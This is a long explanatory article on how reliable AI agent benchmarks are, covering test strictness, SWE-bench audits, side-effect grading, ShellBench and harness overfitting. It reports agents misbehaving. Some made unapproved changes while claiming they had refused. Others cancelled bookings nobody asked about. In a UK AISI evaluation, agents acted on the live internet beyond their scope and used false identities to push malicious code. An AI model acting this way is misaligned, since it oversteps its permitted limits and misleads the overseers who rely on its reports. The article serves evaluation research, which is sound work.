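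Aggarwal and Hu gave the issue and the tests for all 500 tasks to two language models from different companies. They counted a task as too strict only if both models thought that a reasonable correct fix would fail its tests. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, the pair caught 89% of those that were too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest. Across the whole benchmark, the pair flagged 23% of tasks. The same correction for known error rates barely changes that figure, but it assumes that the pair is as accurate on borderline tasks as on clear ones.

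The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. This may be because the tests reject good work or because the flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Under the looser tests, 61% passed.

Loosening a test lets more patches pass, whether or not they are correct. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete fixes. So the 61% is an upper bound on how many of these patches were correct. Counting all of them as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points.

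### Tests that accept bad patches

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model often failed. Such an audit will find tests that are too strict, because they cause failures, but it will mostly miss tests that are too weak, because they let wrong solutions pass. Weak tests inflate scores, so an audit that misses them will make the benchmark seem harsher than it is.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them.

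In one Django task, for example, 25 incorrect patches passed the original test. The code has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The correct fix converts the password to text, but these patches don't. They passed because the test uses the password "secret", which is already text. They fail when a test supplies a password stored as a number.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, about one in five. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. The average loss was 14.6 points. Yu and colleagues classified a sample of 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

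The one-in-five figure is a share of passing patches, so it differs from the false-pass rate *a*, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. The 30 submissions made 15,000 attempts in total, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those failed patches were wrong and the stronger tests are right, the agents produced 6,143 wrong patches and the original tests passed 2,184 of them, so *a* was about 36%. At that rate, a true gain of 10 points would appear as a gain of about 6.

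Stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks where a test required something specific to the reference patch, and corrected those tests. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the fair objection that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of good patches that the new tests reject, which remains unknown. Excluding the 53 tasks from the re-evaluation reduces the average loss from 14.6 to 11.2 points.

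For leading submissions to the same benchmark, loosening the overly strict tests adds about 9 points at most, and strengthening the weak ones removes 11 to 15. Combining the two corrections would not give a reliable true score, since the first is an upper bound and the second relies on tests that a model wrote. The rankings are less reliable than the general level of scores. Loosening the strict tests changes the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, and strengthening the weak ones changes the rank of all 30.

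### The audit and repair of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July the company published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their review classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

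The four kinds of fault were overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements the tests enforced, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The two reviews differed most on the last kind, which was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers but 4.1% according to the pipeline. Both figures look low given that stronger tests by Yu and colleagues cut scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Weak tests are probably easier to find by running wrong patches against them than by reading them.

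The broken tasks can explain only part of the rise in scores. The score went up by 57 points, and the tasks that the engineers called broken could account for at most 34 of those, even if agents went from failing all of them to passing all of them. At least 23 points must have come from tasks in which the auditors found no fault. (Agents may have remembered or looked up some of those solutions, which is a separate problem.) The audit also makes the last 20% much harder to interpret, because many of the remaining failures may be caused by faults in the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

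A repaired version followed within months. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) required the instructions in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* to state every behaviour that a hidden test checks. They discarded 89 tasks, repaired 391, and left the other 251 unchanged apart from improvements to the grading software that all tasks share. When engineers reworded a task's instructions after an audit, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text alone.

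Some of these repairs lowered *b* while ability stayed the same. In one task, every correct patch also had to update a sample settings file. The old grader couldn't install its tests over the edited file, so it recorded a failure. The repaired grader restores the file first, and the same patch now passes. Faults of this kind accounted for 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

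Other repairs changed the task itself. A program that lists the applications on a Mac had to report one of them as "Sample", but the instructions never said to drop the ending ".app". None of the five systems solved the task until the engineers added that requirement, and then all five did. A higher score on the new version than on the old one is therefore not evidence of progress.

Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks. A score can't exceed 1 − *b* by much without false passes, so very few of the remaining tests can be rejecting its good work. The score shows much less about false passes, because weak tests also produce high scores. The engineers discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests but, with one small exception, didn't write stronger tests.

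Dan and colleagues repaired instructions and kept the tests, while Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests and kept the instructions. Stating a test's requirement in the instructions can give away part of the solution, and loosening the test can let bad patches through. One of Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests accepts any absolute file path that contains the program's name, including paths that are plainly wrong. Adding a sentence to the instructions is usually safer when the test checks a detail of outward behaviour, such as the exact name in a report, but if the test depends on the name of an internal function, it is better to rewrite the test or drop the task.

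### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Benchmarks outside coding have these faults too. Zhu and colleagues, who separated task validity from outcome validity, built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around that distinction. According to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the checklist has 43 items, drawn from the researchers' own experience, known faults, and 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use.

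The items on task validity concern the environment and tools. For example, the designer should wipe all traces of one task before the next begins, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and supply an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. For hidden tests, someone should check the tests by hand and measure how much of the code they run. For a state comparison, the reference should include every state that a successful agent could produce, and the grader should also check parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch. For a text search, an agent should not be able to pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. A third part covers reporting, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and simple baselines.

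Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. These counts don't distinguish a small flaw from a ruinous one, so the measured effects are more informative:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | an untouched database passes when the request is impossible | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
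| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on copies of websites) | text search ignores wrong additions, and a model judge makes mistakes | up to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | websites changed, so grading scripts no longer find the right part of the page in 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
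| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | a command counts as executed if its name appears in a log | 32.5 points too high |

The τ-bench figure is the score of the do-nothing agent, which passes every airline task where the right response is to refuse. Only 6% of retail tasks are like this, so the agent passes very few of them. In another 2% of airline tasks, the grader checks for text that is already in the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database to the customer.

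The impossible tasks are worth keeping because a service agent that grants forbidden requests can cost a company money. The grader could also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it must refuse. Or the designer could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and give credit only for handling both correctly, so that an agent that always does nothing would get no credit. At the very least, designers should report the do-nothing score alongside the scores of real agents, such as GPT-4o's 35%.

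Meeting a checklist item doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, which satisfies the item on checking tests by hand, but OpenAI later found 82 flawed tasks. Trial runs can catch flaws that reviewers miss when reading the tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' runs of CVE-Bench, agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often. The researchers investigated and found that agents could reach a forbidden server directly, without attacking the website.

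### Checking a new grader

The company can test its price-quote grader before it lets an agent near it, by feeding it work whose quality it already knows.

The first test of the grader is the reference solution, a finished quote for 40 pumps at $43,700. If it fails, the fault lies in the grader or the environment. Grading it ten times or so will also show whether the verdict changes by chance. The second test is the empty solution, an untouched folder, which must fail unless doing nothing is the right response.

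Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes and the empty patch fails on all 642 of their tasks, and any benchmark should meet that standard. But these two checks can't reveal a test that is too strict, because its author wrote it to fit the reference solution. The pylint task with the unstated function name, for example, would pass both checks. They also can't reveal a weak test, since even a weak test can fail an empty patch.

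Estimating *b* requires varied correct solutions. The best source is a few people who get the agent's instructions and haven't seen the grader. One may enter the total as a number, another as text with a dollar sign, and a third on a second sheet. If the grader rejects a quote that the sales manager would send, the company must either accept that format or specify one in the instructions. Work by strong agents is also useful. During the repair of SWE-bench Pro, examining failed runs exposed 39 suspect tasks that reading the instructions and tests had missed.

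The company can estimate *a* by grading wrong solutions, which should be near misses. It already knows two likely ones, $41,040 from last year's price list and $46,000 without the discount. A third, easier to overlook, is a quote for 38 pumps at the full price of $1,150. This also comes to exactly $43,700, so a grader that checks only the total will pass a quote with the wrong quantity and no discount. The grader should therefore also check the quantity, unit price and discount. The company should also test it with a spreadsheet that lists all the candidate totals, in case it accepts any file that contains the right number somewhere.

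Suppose the company tests the grader on 20 correct quotes and 20 wrong ones, and the grader rejects 2 of the correct quotes and accepts none of the wrong ones. The estimate of *b* is 10%. The estimate of *a* is zero, but with only 20 attempts the true rate could be as high as 14%. Both estimates apply only to the kinds of mistake the company thought of, so it should add examples whenever a real run produces a surprising verdict.

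After each repair to the grader, the company should rerun the whole collection, because a change that makes the grader accept a good quote may also make it accept a bad one. The company should also keep the files that every agent produced, so it can regrade the old agents' work with the new grader and compare old and new agents by the same standard.

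## Recording side effects as well as results

A side effect is a change the agent makes that is not part of its task. The company's grader may judge every quote correctly and still miss that the agent overwrote the price list while preparing one. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes its task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. Users can easily overlook such harm because they see a finished task and have little reason to check further.

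### One flight booked, another cancelled

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Denver on 12 May for at most $300. She already has a ticket to Boston for 9 May. The agent books a Denver flight for $240, decides that the two trips are too close together, and cancels the Boston ticket. A grader that checks only for a confirmed Denver booking will pass this run.

To catch the cancellation, the evaluator copies the airline's database before and after the run, and a program lists every difference between the copies. The program then checks each difference against a list of permitted changes that the task's designer wrote in advance.

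| Record | Before | After | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver booking | none | confirmed | yes, required |
| Card charges | $0 | $240 | yes, up to $300 |
| Time of last update | 09:00 | 09:04 | ignored |
| Boston booking | confirmed | cancelled | no |
| Travel credit | $0 | $180 | no |

The last two changes are side effects, so the run fails. τ-bench would catch them too, because it compares the database with a single correct version, but a list of permitted changes can also allow harmless choices, such as which seat the agent picks.

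AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, is an early example of recording side effects as well as results. It has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, including versions of Gmail and Venmo. *ProST* (2025) describes how hand-written tests check the final state of AppWorld's database. Some of these tests check for changes that nobody requested.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies a strict rule about side effects to tasks on copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. A run fails if the agent adds, deletes or alters any record in a way that the task doesn't expect, unless the change involves only fields that the designers chose to ignore, such as timestamps.

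The comparison program can also miss changes. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested for this before the experiment by deliberately damaging each type of database and confirming that the program detected the damage.

### What a comparison of two snapshots misses

Comparing snapshots of a database from before and after a task doesn't show what the agent did in between. If the agent cancels a traveller's Boston ticket and then restores it, the final database may look untouched, even though she has received an alarming email and could have lost her seat. The comparison also misses privacy violations that change no records, such as opening her medical file to guess which seat she needs.

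Rules on forbidden actions cover some of these cases. A program can flag or block any call that cancels a booking the traveller didn't mention, or that opens a medical file. Because the program runs alongside the agent, it also detects attempts that fail. The database study counts destructive commands whether or not they succeed. But such rules cover only the harms that someone foresaw, and a rule that lets the agent send email won't stop it from writing to the wrong person.

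*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a permitted-change list to the record of actions instead of the final state. Its grader extracts every successful write (an action that changes something) and removes the permitted ones:

unauthorized writes = all writes − (writes the user authorized + routine bookkeeping)

A cancellation that the agent later reverses stays in this count. The grader ignores reads, however, so it would miss the medical file.

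A person or a language model can also review the whole record, including what the agent read and what it told the user. This is slower and less consistent, and the agent's account can mislead the reviewer. In one task from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), the agent must not change a computer system until a review board approves the change. Models from one family made the change while saying they had refused. According to Khurdi, grading from the transcript counts those runs as safe refusals, and only the database comparison reveals the change. Undoing the change wouldn't fully repair the damage, because the agent would still have acted without the required approval.

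An evaluation needs to compare states to find lasting changes and use the action record to find everything else. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes combining these methods for 507 business tasks. Its grader compares databases, which reveals duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Further checks cover requirements that can't be confirmed from a database.

One clean run is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of Khurdi's 32 runs, so a single test would have missed the problem about 84% of the time. No model in his study caused damage on every run of a task.

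### "Corrupt success" in τ-bench

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to review full transcripts for failures that τ-bench's database comparison misses. The transcripts came from three models, each of which attempted every task four times. They call a run a corrupt success if it passes τ-bench but breaks at least one of six requirements: the agent must follow the shop's or airline's policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, claim only actions it took, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

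About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt by this standard. For Mistral-Large-3, the share was 76% in the retail tasks and 78% in the airline tasks. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. The reviewing model therefore raised few false alarms in those tasks, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

These percentages are not rates of serious harm, because an invented flight detail counts as much as a forbidden refund. Over half of Mistral's airline violations were misstatements of data or policy. *AgentS4D* (2026) reports a similarly high figure, with 71% of completed runs judged unsafe, but its tasks included deliberately planted risks, so that figure doesn't show how often agents cause damage in everyday use either.

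### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to grade safety inside everyday tasks. The OpenClaw Foundation published its results in November 2026. The team took about 10.5 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share and sorted them into 233 common scenarios, from which developers built 100 tasks. A typical workspace holds 188 files, some of them out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. Four people besides the developer reviewed each task.

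Code grades ten of the tasks. For the other 90, a language model checks the agent's work against yes-or-no criteria, 340 on correctness and 381 on safety. A run must meet every criterion to pass. One safety criterion forbids the agent to mention a private calendar entry when it replies to a clinic. Another forbids it to recommend duplicate or incorrect freight payments, but agents did so in 40% of attempts at that task.

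The researchers tested twelve models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, running each task three times at each setting. They left out one combination of model and harness, for a total of 53,100 runs. Overall, 44.4% of runs passed. At least one run passed in 61.2% of the sets of three runs at the same setting, and all three passed in 28.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, the best model, the three figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%.

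The choice of harness mattered much less on average than the choice of model, with harness averages between 42.9% and 45.2%. It mattered more for some models. In Claude Code, for example, Muse Wonder Full scored 9 points below its average. Among the top models, price was a poor guide to quality. An attempt with GPT-6.1 Sol cost an estimated $0.19 in tokens, compared with $1.10 for Astra, but Sol's pass rate was only about one point lower.

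Some failed runs were still useful. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files supporting its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but 331 runs failed only because they didn't name the required files. Rubio-Licht reports that omitted information caused 51% of failures across the benchmark, and that the agent had usually already found that information.

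The first column of the table below, calculated from the published pass and violation rates, shows how often each model met all the correctness criteria.

| Model | Correct | Correct and safe | Any safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.4% | 61.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.1% | 61.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.1% | 58.7% | 20.6% |
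| Muse Wonder Full | 51.0% | 47.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 47.0% | 16.2% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 39.7% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.3% | 37.9% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 35.4% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.6% | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.4% | 18.8% | 20.6% |

Across all runs, 15.7% broke at least one safety requirement. Among the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 did so, or 9.9%.

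Some of these violations are omissions. In the 20 tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails it. The researchers judge that omissions can also cause failure on six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group, so the 15.7% partly measures incomplete answers.

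The judge is another source of error. Human annotators agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures they rechecked, which suggests that many reported violations were false alarms. But they also disagreed with 3 of the 84 passes they rechecked. Since about 94% of all safety verdicts were passes, even this small error rate could hide as many violations as the false alarms added. The samples are too small to show whether the overall figure is too high or too low. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models under test, so it may have favoured its own work.

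### Success without violation

ShellBench's pass rate is an example of a combined measure, success without violation, which is the share of all runs that complete the task and break no rule. If *p* is the share of runs that complete the task and *v* is the share of those that break a rule, then

success without violation = *p*(1 − *v*)

Suppose agent A completes 80 of 100 bookings but changes something it shouldn't in 20 of those 80. Agent B completes 72 and makes such a change in only 4 of them. A completes 8 more bookings overall, but B completes 68 without an improper change, compared with 60 for A.

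The rankings of real models can change in the same way. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the ShellBench table on correctness alone, though by a margin too small to mean much, and drops to fourth when safety is also scored. On the τ-bench retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61%, but after Cao and colleagues removed the corrupt successes, Kimi led 27% to 16%.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that 12.8% of successful runs included unauthorized writes, in tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Qwen 3.5 Plus reached the goal in 90.5% of the 201 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.6%. Without the runs with unauthorized writes, the success rates fall to 67.6% for Qwen and 81.1% for Gemini.

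Part of that reversal comes from how the benchmark scores 45 ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question before acting. Those tasks have no goal to check, so every run counts as successful, and any write counts as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized write. The published percentages imply that Qwen reached the goal on 137 of these tasks, 118 of them cleanly, and that Gemini reached it on 127, all cleanly. Gemini still moves ahead when only clean successes count, but each model attempted each task only once, so its nine-task lead could be due to chance.

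A combined score also hides damage in runs that fail anyway. Of the 8,340 ShellBench runs that broke a safety requirement, 5,751 also got something else wrong. A score that counts only success without violation gives those runs the same zero as a harmless failure, so evaluators should also publish the violation rate across all runs.

A violation rate isn't enough by itself either. *BARC-Bench* (2026) lets an agent pass by completing the task safely or by declining to proceed, so an agent that always declined would get a perfect score. BenchFlow's *ClawsBench* avoids this problem by reporting both the task success rate and the unsafe action rate.

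### Large harms and harmless initiative

A yes-or-no rule treats a cancelled ticket and a needless calendar note as equally bad, a weakness that Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their own measure. If one agent cancels a $900 ticket in one of 100 runs and another adds a needless note in ten of 100, the second has ten times the violation rate, but most travellers would prefer the second agent.

Researchers have tried several ways to measure the size of a harm. Khurdi assigns each type of damage a severity class and, where the database contains prices, a dollar value. The database study uses the database's own tools to try to recover lost data, and separately counts the data that stays lost. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) runs a fixed series of later events on the final state and measures harm as the share of those events that fail. For the traveller, one such event would be checking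 in for Boston.

Each of these measures has limits. A dollar value doesn't capture a breach of privacy, recovery takes staff time, and the later events include only those the designers thought of. Combining them into one weighted score would make the ranking depend on the choice of weights. It is clearer to report the number of violations in each severity class, and to decide before the runs which classes will fail a run outright.

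Strict rules can also penalise helpful behaviour. Suppose the agent preparing a quote notices an outdated phone number in the clinic's contact record and corrects it. The run fails under the Agent-Diff rule, though many sales managers would welcome the correction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* similarly counts it as a violation when an agent replies to a customer about an outage and also comments on the linked internal ticket.

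This objection is partly valid. Three outside annotators reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them, but they reached no majority on others. Counting only writes that people outside the organisation could see lowered the violation rate from 15.2% to 7.6% of all runs. Large differences between models remained, so the strictness of the rule seems to affect comparisons between models less than it affects the rate itself.

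Telling three models to confirm before acting reduced unauthorized writes by 52 to 71%, but it also lowered their goal completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

A list of permitted changes can allow for initiative by including optional changes, such as correcting a phone number, that don't affect the score. The instructions should also state any limit that a reasonable assistant couldn't guess. Otherwise the test has the same fault as one that requires a function name the instructions never mention. Obvious limits, such as not canceling the Boston flight, shouldn't need to be stated.

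### Evaluations that affect the real world

The damage described so far was to copies of databases and simulated inboxes, but in 2026 agents under test also acted on real people and organisations. The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

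In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. The agents did not break out of their test environment, a point Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stresses. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

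A grader that checked only whether the agent had solved the challenge would have missed these side effects. Comparing the simulated network before and after would also have missed them, because they occurred outside that network and nobody can take a snapshot of the whole internet. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic, and the team then searched the records of all the runs.

The incident also meant that the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and materials that one agent had left behind. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included an out-of-scope action, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would take one from a clean start.

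OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, and AISI warns that agents can cause unintended harm during research as well as through misuse of public models. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run and adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

When an evaluation needs live websites, its designers can still block the final step. Neurohive's *ClawBench* describes a test with 153 everyday online tasks, in which a browser extension records the final request, such as a payment or a job application, and blocks it before it reaches the website. This stops the action the designers expected, but an agent could still message a stranger along the way, so the evaluator also needs to limit which sites and accounts the agent can reach. Before the next run,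 the evaluator has to remove anything the agent left behind, for the sake of the people affected and to keep the runs independent.

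## Testing whether a gain holds on tasks the system was not tuned for

An agent can pass realistic tasks under an accurate grader, damage nothing, and still do much worse on the next job it gets. One likely reason is benchmark coupling, which can come about in three ways:

- The model met the benchmark's problems, or practice tasks much like them, during training.
- Developers adjusted the harness on the same tasks that later scored it.
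- Developers wrote the tools and prompts for one benchmark.

A system can become tuned to a benchmark without anyone intending to cheat. Training data comes largely from the public web, where most benchmarks are, and a developer who fixes the failures from each benchmark run is tuning the system to that benchmark.

### Problems and fixes in the training data

The issues, discussions and fixes in SWE-bench Verified all come from public projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized details of them. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit details from the model being tested, and could change its approach depending on what had worked. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that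 GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

All three models reproduced exact fixes or word-for-word details for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced Django's corrected rule for valid usernames, with the right line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the comment above it.

The probe shows exposure but doesn't measure how many points it added. OpenAI's report doesn't count the tasks each model remembered, and a model that produces a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not recall it in an ordinary run. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is better evidence that exposure affected scores. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter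 around version 4.1 or 4.2. A programmer with only the issue and the old code could not have known the name.

Recall helps most on tasks like this one, where the test demands a name the task doesn't state. Even a skilled model will rarely pass such a test unless it remembers the name. By contrast, if a model already solves 90% of the tasks with sound tests, memory can raise its score on them by at most 10 points. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified therefore increase the value of having seen the answers. Those 31 passes are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, more than the gap between many leading models.

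OpenAI's probe also lacks a control. A model may reproduce a Django fix because the benchmark leaked into its training data, or because it has read a lot of Django code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) presents another coding benchmark and tests for this difference. Its researchers showed models the first 40% of a block of changed code and asked for the rest. Claude Fable 5 reproduced almost word for word 15.1% of the benchmark's blocks and 14.5% of other blocks that were in the same projects before its training ended. The model had memorized parts of the projects, but there was no sign of special exposure to the benchmark. The researchers also found no evidence that memorization changed the ranking, but caution that their data can't rule out an effect.

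*SWE Atlas* (2026) checks for copying by measuring how closely passing solutions match the reference patch. It found no pattern of word-for-word recall. This check is easy to run, but it would miss a model that had memorized one crucial function name and generated the rest.

An agent can also find the answers during the test. *Glasseek* (2026) calls this external leakage, as opposed to the internal leakage of memorized answers. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. Blocking the network stops this kind of copying but doesn't stop a model from using answers it has memorized, so internal leakage needs a different remedy.

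Training on similar tasks is harder to detect than training on the test tasks themselves, because there may be no memorized answer to recite. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that turns GitHub issues into tasks. The pipeline supplies a regularly updated test and has also produced more than 21,000 Python tasks suitable for training agents. A test task could be new to a model trained on that collection and still have the same format, tools and style of grading as the training tasks.

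### Harnesses tuned on the tasks that score them

Developers used to improve harnesses by reading failed runs and changing the instructions or tools by hand. In automatic harness evolution, a language model reads the records of earlier runs, edits the harness, runs the tasks again and repeats the process.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to how earlier studies measured gains from harness evolution. The studies didn't compare it with trying each task several times on the same budget. They also used test results from a benchmark to guide the search, then reported the final score on that same benchmark.

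To address the first objection, Wang and colleagues gave each method five rounds or attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and started from a harness with a single command-line tool. Without access to the tests, the starting harness averaged 68.2% in one attempt. Making five separate attempts and letting the model pick the best raised this to 72.3%, but the evolved harness scored 67.4%.

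When the methods could use the tests, five separate attempts produced at least one pass on 82.0% of tasks, compared with 79.0% for harness evolution. In a single attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks and the starting harness solved 67.6%. The 82.0% shows that repeated attempts alone can produce a gain that looks like better harness design, but it isn't a realistic figure for a product, since customers have no hidden tests to pick out the successful attempt.

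To address the second objection, the researchers evolved the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Each test task is worth about 3 points, so the study could have missed a small real improvement, but the result is evidence against a large one.

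Terminal-Bench may also leave little for a harness to improve, because a capable model with a command line already has most of what it needs. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with a harness revised during play, and 43.3 with repeated refinement in a fixed harness on the same budget. The agent adapted to each game separately, so the result shows that it can learn from feedback during a test, but not that a harness revised for one game would help in another.

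In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger held-out test, comparing their method with Agentic Harness Engineering, the method that Wang and colleagues had tested. The *Harness Compass* method forbids edits that mention a particular task, test or project-specific function. They evolved harnesses for GPT-5.4 on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and kept the other 450 for the final comparison.

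| Harness | 50 tuning tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Harness Compass, ban on task-specific edits only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| The same, plus the agent's comments on its failures | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full Harness Compass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

Agentic Harness Engineering gained 9 points on the tuning tasks but only about 3 on the held-out tasks, while the full Harness Compass method kept most of its gain. The two versions that tied at 66.0% on the tuning tasks were 4.6 points apart on the held-out tasks, so a developer couldn't have told from the tuning score which was better. The version with the agent's comments scored higher than the simpler one on the tuning tasks but lower on the held-out tasks.

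Some of this shrinkage would occur even if no edit were specific to a task. A score near 60% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so when a developer tries many harnesses and keeps the highest scorer, its score is probably due partly to luck that won't carry over to new tasks.

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can still share its quirks. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so a trick that suits Django can raise scores on both the tuning tasks and the held-out tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes an average of 89% of the gains from harness evolution to overfitting (fitting a system to the details of its test). It also finds that a gain on held-out tasks may come from a pattern in how the designers built all the problems. In the most extreme cases, the evolved harness had stopped calling the language model.

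### Tools and prompts written for one benchmark

A developer can build the same kind of dependence by hand. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes STeP, an agent that then led the WebArena leaderboard. WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than 10 points above the next agent. It contained fixed procedures for kinds of task that appear in WebArena. For instance, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This procedure would fail if the site changed its addresses.

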